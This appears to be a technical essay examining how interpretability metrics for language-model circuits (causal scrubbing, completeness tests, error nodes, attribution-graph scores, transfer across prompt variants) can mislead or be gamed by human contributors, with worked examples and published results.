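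Something similar happened in one of Redwood's own experiments, on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". One head checks each position for evidence that a bracket closes before it opens. When scrubbing drew all the information at a position from a single input, the hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss. Splitting the information into two separately drawn parts raised this to 81%, and using four parts raised it to 84%. These more specific hypotheses should have scored no better. Chan and colleagues concluded that separate draws had diluted stray signals of imbalance, and that the improvement was not legitimate.

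### Scoring each input separately

Comparing the average error separately for each input detects the errors that cancel in both of Scheurer and colleagues' counterexamples. In the XOR example, the average error rises by 0.5 on two inputs and falls by 0.5 on the other two. In the offset example, it falls from 2 to 1 for inputs that end in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 for inputs that end in −1. Averaging the absolute changes gives 0.5 for XOR and 1 for the offset example, instead of zero. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this kind of check and report that Redwood's researchers had also begun to look at individual losses.

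A tester could also ignore the right answers and measure how far the scrubbed model's outputs are from the original model's, for example with KL divergence. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, argued against this in the discussion of the counterexamples. Researchers often want to explain an average, such as a model's low loss, and some of the model's behaviour is noise that is irrelevant to that average. A test that compares outputs would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce the noise. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix*, which accompanies Redwood's post, makes the same argument with a randomly initialised model. Explaining that model's full behaviour would mean explaining every arbitrary output, although the model does nothing interesting.

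Suppose a model computes the right number and then adds a stray signal of 1 or −1 that is unrelated to the task. A hypothesis correctly describes the computation and treats the stray signal as unimportant. Scrubbing replaces that signal with one from another input, so the average absolute error stays at 1. But the output changes by 2 in half of the runs, or by 1 on average. The average change was the same in the offset example, where the hypothesis was false, so output distance alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

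A critic in the same discussion replied that if interference changes the outputs, then a hypothesis that treats it as irrelevant is wrong, and the test should show it. Otherwise people can propose whatever they like and dismiss discrepancies as random fluctuations. The critic also said that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may be decisive on another. For example, a leftover memorised pattern could be harmless on the test prompts but ruin the model's answers elsewhere.

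For a gate, the critic's position is stronger. Shlegeris's argument works when the researcher knows that the leftover variation is noise, but at a gate the contributor decides what counts as noise and benefits from including more of the variation. Zhang and colleagues' circuits show that leftover variation can matter, since the published indirect object circuit had good average faithfulness but reproduced few of the model's errors. An organiser who wants to allow for noise could ask contributors to name the noisy activations in advance, then resample only those on a different kind of prompt.

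Comparing outputs can also produce false positives. One reader of the appendix imagined a network that computes sin(x), tested on data for which the right answer is always 0. A hypothesis that turned its output into cos(x) would have the same average squared error over a full cycle, so the reader proposed comparing outputs instead. One of Redwood's researchers agreed that this would produce fewer false positives, but gave an example in which it would still fail. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components, a circuit with only the first has exactly the right output but leaves out the other two.

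### Letting an opponent choose the swaps

Scrubbing normally makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can and chooses replacements at random. If a hypothesis is true, making only some of those swaps should also be harmless. Shlegeris therefore suggested looking for the set of permitted swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst.

One way to expose errors that cancel is to let an opponent add a second hypothesis. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix defines the join of two hypotheses as one that permits a swap only if both do, so the opponent can forbid swaps but can't introduce new ones.

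In the XOR example, the original hypothesis permits exchanging 00 with 10 and 01 with 11. The opponent forbids the exchange between 01 and 11, which was correcting some of the program's mistakes. The errors on 00 and 10 still rise from 0 to 0.5, while those on 01 and 11 stay at 1. The average error therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the false hypothesis fails. In the bracket experiment, an opponent can also return the score from 84% to 77% by requiring scrubbing to draw all the information at a position from one input.

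No join in the adversarial version exposes the offset example, although a member of Scheurer's team expected that version to handle both counterexamples. However the opponent divides the inputs into interchangeable groups, random replacement within a group changes 1 to −1 as often as it changes −1 to 1. The error falls by 2 in one case and rises by 2 in the other, so the average error stays at 2.

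Another commenter proposed a harsher test that does work here. If a hypothesis treats several values as equivalent, the opponent may replace all of them with whichever one does the most damage. In the offset example, the opponent always uses 1 as the last number. The error stays at 2 for inputs that already end in 1 and rises to 4 for inputs that end in −1, so the average error rises to 3.

The harsher test can also reject true claims. Suppose a model is right on 99% of inputs, but a stray signal adds 10 to its answer on the other 1%, so its average error is 0.1. A hypothesis correctly describes the main computation and treats the stray signal as unimportant. An opponent who always picks the worst permitted value adds 10 to every answer, which raises the average error to 10. The result is also a poor measure of how wrong the hypothesis is, as the member of Scheurer's team pointed out. Searches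 for worst-case inputs to published circuits have a similar problem.

Joins are also difficult in practice because researchers often rearrange the model's graph before stating a hypothesis, and an opponent may need an arrangement that is incompatible with the contributor's. The appendix reports that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on related theory, had tried to solve this problem for some time without success. Redwood also suspects that no efficient test can reject every false explanation.

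### Vague claims and free rewriting

Two algorithms are extensionally equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, both sort a list but use different steps. If a hypothesis represents the whole sorting process as one node, causal scrubbing can't show which algorithm the model uses.

Scheurer and colleagues built a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, with x and y between 1 and 9. The hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y has a scrubbed loss of zero, because the two calculations always agree on these inputs. But the program never compares x and y directly, and the calculations disagree if one number is negative. For x = 1 and y = −1, x is greater than y, but 1/x is not less than 1/y.

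A more detailed hypothesis reduces the problem. If a contributor divides quicksort into several nodes and the model uses mergesort, scrubbing should produce errors. But those errors would lower the score, so contributors have little reason to add detail. As a reference point for their bracket model, Chan and colleagues used a one-node hypothesis in which the model's whole output represents whether the string is balanced. It recovers 100% of the loss by construction and explains nothing about how the model works. As their real hypotheses became more detailed, the score fell from 93% to 72%. A gate at 90% would have accepted the least detailed of these and rejected the rest.

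A hypothesis can also name a slightly wrong feature. Chan and colleagues first proposed that two heads check whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and this hypothesis scored 88%. They had reason to think the heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket, and including this raised the score to 93%. They point out that nobody could have told from the 88% alone that the hypothesis was incomplete. If two features almost always occur together, naming the wrong one hardly lowers the score.

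Researchers may also rewrite a model in any form that gives the same outputs. One useful rewrite splits an activation a(x) into an estimate and a residual:

a(x) = φ(x) + [a(x) − φ(x)]

Here φ(x) is the researcher's formula for the activation. Under the hypothesis, φ(x) matters and the residual doesn't, so scrubbing takes the residual from a random input. If the formula is poor, the residual contains information the model uses, and the loss should rise. Chan and colleagues used this to test whether one head in the bracket model represents the proportion of opening brackets along a single direction. Replacing the head's output with their formula plus a random residual left the score at 88%, which supports that claim.

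However, nothing in the method limits how complicated φ can be. A contributor could fit a large network to the activation, or list its value for every test input in a table. The residual would then be close to zero, and resampling it would do no damage, even if φ were useless for understanding the model. This resembles the problem with alignment maps that do the computing themselves. The appendix acknowledges that trivial rewrites are possible, such as replacing the whole function with a lookup table, and leaves it to people to judge whether an explanation is enlightening. Some feature circuits have a term similar to the residual, called an error node.

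### A score of 72% and a constant guess

The bracket experiments also show how much a percentage depends on its baseline. The original model had an accuracy of 99.99% and a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the right answers raised the loss to 4.30, because the model was very confident and confident wrong answers produce a high loss. Chan and colleagues used 4.30 as 0% on their scale.

Only 26% of the strings were balanced. Somebody who ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of

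−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

On Redwood's scale, this constant guess recovers 87% of the loss. The last column of the table rescales the results so that the constant guess scores 0%.

| What the hypothesis specifies | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Relative to a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| What three key heads check | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Also how two of them check the bracket count | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
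| Also how the third checks the nesting (without the count details) | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| All of these | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The full hypothesis has more than twice the loss of the constant guess, even though 72% sounds fairly good. The 0.53 has a standard error of 0.04, so it is also barely distinguishable from a constant guess.

Redwood's researchers conceded that they should have included the comparison, but maintained that the explanation was still meaningful. The scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected that a simple recalibration to make its probabilities less extreme would give a much lower loss than the constant guess. They don't report having tried it, but their accuracy figures support their view. With the full hypothesis, the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always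 answering "unbalanced".

So the hypothesis captured something about how the model works, but the percentage can't serve as a pass mark on its own, because a gate at 80% would accept a constant guess. One commenter didn't object to measuring models where they do worse than a constant guess, but thought nobody else should be expected to care about the numbers without much more justification. Shlegeris later called it a substantial mistake to have thought the meaning of "loss explained" was clear, and proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

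## What completeness tests miss

A circuit can closely match a model's behaviour but leave out parts the model uses, because another part does the same job. Completeness tests check for such omissions by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their behaviour.

### Redundant paths

Wang and colleagues defined completeness with a formula. Let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and K any set of parts from the circuit. The incompleteness score for K is

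|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where C \ K means the circuit without K. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible K.

Suppose a model has two separate paths that each compute the right name, and the next component needs a signal from at least one of them (a logical OR). The model's logit difference is 3.5 if either path works and 0 if neither does. A contributor submits only the first path.

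| Parts removed (K) | Submitted circuit | Full model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| First path | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The circuit is already perfectly faithful, so adding the second path would only double its size. A search that rewards small circuits will therefore drop one path.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how circuit searches miss connections. Most search methods start from a clean run, replace connections with corrupted values, and keep those whose replacement changes the output. Corrupting one input to an OR gate changes nothing, so the search discards it, and the other input then becomes essential. Searches that start from a corrupted run and restore connections find both inputs to an OR gate, because restoring either one restores the output. But they can miss the inputs to an AND gate,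 which needs all of its inputs at once.

Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of search. Connections that only the first search finds should belong to ANDs, and connections that only the second finds should belong to ORs. They tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Removing one supposed OR connection had little effect, while removing one supposed AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. The two searches must return circuits of similar size, or the method misclassifies connections whose effects simply add up.

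### Choosing what to remove

The published circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They removed ten random sets, whole groups such as the name movers, and sets that a greedy search built one head at a time.

The random sets and the groups all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found sets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

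The greedy search was also poor at ranking circuits. Tests on random sets and whole groups easily showed that the cruder circuit, which lacked the backup and negative name movers, was incomplete. Under greedy search, it and the fuller circuit had similarly large scores, so a gate based on the worst score found would not have distinguished them.

The paper also describes the search inconsistently. According to the text, each step picks the head that most increases the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in the appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, without using the full model. This may be a slip in the write-up, but the two rules can find different sets. Suppose a head matters in the full model but does nothing in the circuit because the circuit omits the parts that read from it. Removing that head wouldn't change the circuit's score, so the appendix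 rule would not favor it.

A contributor who knows how the organiser chooses K, the set of heads removed from both the circuit and the full model, can get an incomplete circuit through the test. Suppose a circuit has 13 heads. Ten are essential, and the other three are interchangeable, so the circuit works as long as all ten and at least one of the three remain. The full model also has a backup outside the circuit that takes over when all three are gone. Of the 8,192 possible sets K, only the one containing exactly those three heads reveals that the backup is missing from the circuit. Any set that includes an essential head makes both the circuit and the model fail, and every other set leaves at least one of the three running, so both work.

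A test of ten random sets would include the right one about once in 820 attempts. Removing whole groups would expose the omission if the three heads formed a group, but the contributor chooses the groups and can hide the omission by putting one of the three in a group with an essential head. A greedy search on the incompleteness score does better, but it has no guidance at first because removing any single head leaves the score at zero. It succeeds only if it happens to remove two of the three before any essential head, which has a 1 in 26 chance per run, or about one in three over ten runs. If the organiser publishes the search code and its random seed, the contributor can run the search first and submit only a circuit that passes.

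A test that needs less compute removes the whole circuit and checks that the model can no longer do the task. Chen and colleagues use it, partly because trying too few sets K gives unreliable results. The contributor's circuit with only one path of the OR would fail this test, because the model could still use the other path. But a real circuit usually contains a component that both paths depend on, and removing it stops the model from doing the task whether or not the circuit includes the second path. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that disabling the first MLP alone makes the average logit difference negative, so any circuit that includes this MLP would pass.

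### Backup heads

The backup name movers are a real example of redundancy, but messier than an OR. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, many other heads changed their behaviour. The two negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one began to support it. The researchers labelled eight heads as backups, using an effect-size threshold they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and one mainly copies the wrong name. The exact choice of backups made little difference to the circuit's behaviour, so a score would be little help in deciding which heads belong.

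Other functions are spread even more thinly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how three models with 3–4 billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. In one step, about twenty heads copy the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of the identified heads had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. A completeness test that removes only a few heads at a time would barely distinguish a circuit with the right heads from one with the wrong heads.

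Whether a circuit should include backup name movers depends on the claim. They do little when the model runs normally, so an account of its normal operation could reasonably omit them, but an account meant to predict the effect of disabling the name movers must include them.

### When "incomplete" means too many parts

Niels and Iván, who took part in the AI safety research training programme MATS in winter 2023–24, objected that the incompleteness score doesn't measure what its name suggests. When K is empty, the score is the gap between the circuit and the full model, which is Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness. An unfaithful circuit therefore always counts as incomplete, even if its problem is that it includes a superfluous part.

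In their example, node A does a task perfectly by itself. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and the model adds all three outputs. The full model scores 1 because the constants cancel, and A alone also scores 1. A circuit with A and the +1 node scores 0, so it counts as incomplete, but a contributor can make it complete by removing the +1 node.

In the same example, the result of the minimality test depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. The test checks nodes one at a time, and removing either constant from the full model ruins the answer, so both appear necessary. If the researcher treats the two constants as a single node, removing that node changes nothing, so the full model is no longer minimal.

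Separating completeness from faithfulness by comparing how much the circuit's and the full model's scores drop when K is removed would accept circuits that are plainly missing something. Suppose half of a task depends on node A, and the other half on either of two interchangeable nodes, B1 and B2. A circuit with only B1 and B2 scores 0.5, while the full model scores 1. Removing one B node lowers neither score, and removing both lowers each by 0.5. The drops match for every K, although the circuit lacks A. It is better for a gate to report the score for an empty K separately from the others, so that a contributor can see which requirement the circuit failed.

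### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

The completeness formula compares averages, so it can miss what happens on rare prompts. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 test prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated for *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. If a circuit's logit difference were off by 2 on each of those prompts, its average would change by less than 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt comparison avoids this problem. They measured agreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model choose the same answer. A circuit agrees with an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. To allow for close calls, they paired errors with right answers on which the model's margin between the two names was similar, to within 0.1 logits. They found partners for 805 of the 884 errors. With mean ablation, the results for the four circuits were:

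| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement, model right | Agreement, model right on similarly close calls | Agreement, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit (26 heads) | 0.96 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 1.17 | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.99 | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | 1.49 | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so flipping a coin would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half because they usually give the right answer where the model doesn't. The three automated searches were designed to match the model's whole output distribution, so their objectives didn't reward correcting its errors. EAP-IG reproduced the most errors, but its circuit is more than 16 times the size of the other two automated ones.

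One possible explanation is that errors are too rare to influence the search, since they made up only about 1% of the prompts used to find these circuits. In a separate experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Right answers outnumber errors by more than 100 to 1, so overall agreement fell. Searching on 500 errors and 500 right answers had a similar effect, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers.

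Results on other tasks were mixed. On a set of hard science questions, the Gemma-2 model was wrong on 38% of the prompts used for the search, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. For Llama-3.1 on the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of right answers on similarly close calls, so it handled close calls badly in general and had no particular problem with errors. On the Python documentation task, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than right answers (69.4% against 65.6%).

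Zhang and colleagues chose their 63 additions to the published circuit from 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 held-out prompts, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model's 225 errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 right answers, a net gain of 31 prompts.

Comparisons with two controls suggest that the 63 additions contain information about the errors. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of errors. Adding a constant that favours the repeated name to the original circuit's output reproduced only 20.4%, while losing about as many right answers as the 63 additions did.

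The researchers traced two ways in which the missing parts lead the model to the wrong name:

- Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. This changes what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers, which then attend more to the repeated name. Passing only this altered signal to the original circuit's name movers produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers replaced the object information with that of a "snack", the larger circuit gave the right name on 107 of them.
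- Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it. This alone produced the wrong name on 35 of the 137 prompts. Two of the five heads were already in the published circuit, but only at the position of the second "John".

Wang and colleagues' completeness test would have had difficulty finding either, because it only removes parts already in the circuit and never adds any from outside it.

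Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors would be a useful addition to a gate, and it requires only ordinary runs of the circuit and the model. However, the model has to make enough errors, and Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks because it made only seven and five. The check can also be gamed. In one of their experiments, they tailored the replacement values to errors, but shifting the output toward the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors. An organiser would therefore also have to require high agreement on right answers and compare each circuit with a simple shift like this one. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

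### Error nodes in feature circuits

Circuits built from features have another kind of gap, which their authors can see but may still count as part of the circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to split each activation x in Pythia-70M into two parts:

x = x̂ + ε(x)

The reconstruction x̂ is a sum of features that a person may be able to interpret. The error ε(x), which is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x. Marks and colleagues treat the error as a node in the graph, so a circuit can include it like any feature.

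Keeping the errors makes sense when looking for a circuit, because the reconstruction and the error together reproduce the model exactly, and the researcher can see where the dictionary of features falls short. But an error node can carry much more information than a feature. A feature's activation is one number, while an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers. In the extreme case, an autoencoder reconstructs nothing, so x̂ is zero and the error is the whole activation. A circuit made entirely of error nodes would then have a faithfulness of 1 without explaining anything.

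The invented circuit from the first section, which had a logit difference of 3.0 and a faithfulness of 0.83, can serve as a less extreme example. Suppose it consists of features and error nodes. Without the error nodes, its logit difference falls to 1.4 and its faithfulness to 0.30. Both faithfulness scores are correct, but only the second measures just the part of the circuit that somebody could label.

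Marks and colleagues reported results with and without error nodes. With them, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They noted that this comparison is unfair to neurons because an error node is much larger than a neuron. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing those in attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

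"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested completeness by removing circuits from the model. Ablating only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even when all the error nodes stayed in place. So the features were necessary, and the error nodes alone were not enough for the task, but this doesn't show that the features are sufficient without the errors.

Contributors may be tempted to rely on error nodes because high faithfulness takes many features. Hanna and Mueller found that faithfulness close to 1 on their sentences required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and over 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B, too many to label by hand.

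### Scores for attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model produced one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using few active features. Swapping a model's MLPs for transcoders gives a replacement model. The paper's best replacement model for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

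To build a local replacement model for a prompt, researchers add error nodes that make up the difference between the transcoders' outputs and those of the components they replace, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The model's output then matches the original's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it. The match is also guaranteed however bad the transcoders are, so a gate based on matching the output would accept every graph.

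Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. These nodes influence others but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace them back to the prompt. The researchers take the absolute strength of each connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the connections along it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives plain definitions of the two scores:

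- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes along paths running from the prompt's tokens through features alone.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature 2 and 20% from an error node. Feature 2 gets 70% from feature 1 and 30% from another error node, and feature 1 gets all of its input from the prompt. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.56. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, feature 2 a weight of 0.8 and feature 1 a weight of 0.56. The score is

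(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 1) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.56) ≈ 0.81

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for the explained part of a path even if the path leads back to an error.

Hiding nodes alone cannot raise either score, because Ameisen and colleagues count the nodes they prune for readability as errors. In one example, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

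Using more features raises the scores. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1 because nothing is left to reconstruct, though nobody would call that graph an explanation. The paper therefore compares methods at the same number of active features. At 10 to 100 active features, the practical range, one family of transcoders scored higher than a reduced set of neurons, but another did not.

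The replacement score is also higher for short paths. If each step loses 20% of the influence to errors, a three-step path keeps 51% and a five-step path keeps 33%. The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues prefer let one feature write to all later layers, which shortens paths. In one example, this design and an ordinary transcoder for each layer had similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

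Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but the model itself may use longer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer graph contains features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over several layers. The shorter graph doesn't show this reinforcement, but it could still get the higher score. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works through this reinforcement, the shorter graph misrepresents its mechanism.

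Neither score drops when a graph omits how the model computed its attention patterns, because those patterns are held fixed and aren't error nodes. The graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", back to the "B" in the list of options, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

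The scores also vary with the prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both rose with the length of the conversation, and left the explanation to future work. A single pass mark could therefore be easier to reach on long conversations. On a much harder prompt, a disguised request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

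Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare methods and to find prompts where their method works poorly, but say they don't treat them as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". To test whether a graph describes the original model, they change a feature in both the original model and the local replacement model and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, even though the two models' outputs are identical without an intervention.

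## Circuits fitted to the evaluation prompts

A faithfulness score measures how a circuit behaves on one set of prompts, and that set is usually much narrower than the task it is meant to represent. A circuit can therefore pass a gate by relying on something that all the prompts happen to share.

### How a circuit comes to fit its prompts

Researchers usually generate prompts from templates. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. They used only single-token words, so that the words in a template stay at fixed positions and averaging at one position makes sense. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a newer toolkit for finding and testing circuits, automates this approach by filling templates from the columns of a dataset and making each clean prompt the same length as its corrupted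 partner.

Prompts that keep the answer in a fixed position allow shortcuts. Suppose every prompt follows the pattern "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The answer is always the fifth token, counting the comma. If the model has a head that copies the fifth token, a circuit containing little else could score well for any pair of names. Wang and colleagues blocked this particular shortcut by using both name orders.

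The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the score. A common scheme replaces the second "John" with a random name and changes nothing else. Everything the model computes before that word is the same in both runs, so under resample ablation a circuit can omit whatever processes the first two names without lowering its score.

Small prompt sets add a further problem, because an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of replacing each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with estimates from edge attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. A search that averages over a few prompts can easily pick edges that matter mainly for those prompts.

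### Three kinds of held-out test

An organiser can hold back three kinds of prompts:

- New prompts from the same generator put new words into the same templates. Zhang and colleagues split 60,000 prompts so that no pair of names appeared in both the 42,584 training prompts and the 17,416 validation prompts.
- New wordings keep the task but change the sentence, for example from "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" to "How much is 20 plus 40?"
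- A different distribution changes the content or difficulty, for example by using three names instead of two, or ordinary text that no template produced. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the published circuit on variants that can repeat the indirect object's name as well, so that dropping repeated names no longer leaves an answer.

The fifth-token circuit would pass the first test with any number of new names, but it would fail the second as soon as a new wording moved "Mary" to another position. Enlarging the first test would make its score more precise but wouldn't show whether the circuit handles other wordings. A circuit could also handle every rewording of prompts with two names and still fail on prompts with three.

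### Scoring one variant's circuit on another

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how often circuits transfer. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. Some variants changed the wording, and others the difficulty or subject matter. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, then scored it on related variants.

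Let C_i be the circuit from variant i and D_j the test prompts of variant j. The shortfall is

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

The transfer test compares the borrowed circuit with the one found on the target variant itself, using the same prompts. The borrowed circuit could score lower by chance, so Rai and colleagues set a noise floor for each variant. They resampled the variant's 200 test prompts twice, with replacement, and recorded the difference between its own circuit's scores on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056.

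For example, one task lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the third box scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The eighth box's circuit fell 0.12 short of the third box's own circuit on questions about the third box. Both shortfalls exceed the floor of 0.058, so neither circuit transfers.

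Across three models, the 136 pairs of variants came out as follows:

| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Transfers failed in 100 of 272 cases, counting each direction separately. Seven pairs failed in both directions. Three of these came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X", and this failure occurred in every model. Rewording an addition question made no difference.

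The one-way failures are hard to interpret because the noise floor covers variation in the test prompts but not in the search. Circuits found on separate halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard index (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of only 0.58, so some searches may have produced better circuits than others. This seems to have happened in GPT-2 small, where the circuit from prompts that name the giver first scored higher than each variant's own circuit on four of the six other indirect-object variants, and came within 0.06 of it on the other two. That circuit seems to be better in general, which makes the others look as though they fail to transfer to its prompts.

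The rule also doesn't penalize overshooting. In Qwen2.5-7B, it counts the circuit for lists of eight boxes as transferring successfully to lists of two, although that circuit scored 1.98 there and the native circuit scored 1.11.

Searching over more wordings, the obvious remedy, may produce several circuits side by side. Rai and colleagues showed this with whole tasks instead of wordings. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about objects in boxes, and a circuit for the boxes task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, but someone who saw only its two scores might describe it as a single mechanism.

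The researchers' remedy is to group prompts before the search by which edges matter for each prompt. This separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, though the researchers specified the number of groups. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### What a better search can and cannot steady

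*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation: between samples from the same templates, between wordings, and in a circuit's faithfulness from prompt to prompt.

Their new search method, CEAP, reduces the first. Both CEAP and EAP-IG move the input in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and record how strongly the output responds to an edge at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average response by the edge's total change. CEAP multiplies each response by the change during that step:

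EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP score = Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is the edge's activation at step k, g_k is the output's response to it, and K is the number of steps. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 9 and then to 10, and the responses are 1 and 5. EAP-IG gives 10 × 3 = 30, although the output changed by about 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14, which is the CEAP score. Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scoring, unlike EAP-IG's, always ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the output.

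Researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits that CEAP and EAP-IG found across the samples. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and the circuits were about equally faithful.

CEAP did not remove the differences between wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in other tasks and in Pythia-160M. The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task, because nobody can list every possible wording.

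They also tested the weight-sparse transformers by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues to see whether sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all wordings of a task. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may just have been reusing the same neurons for more purposes.

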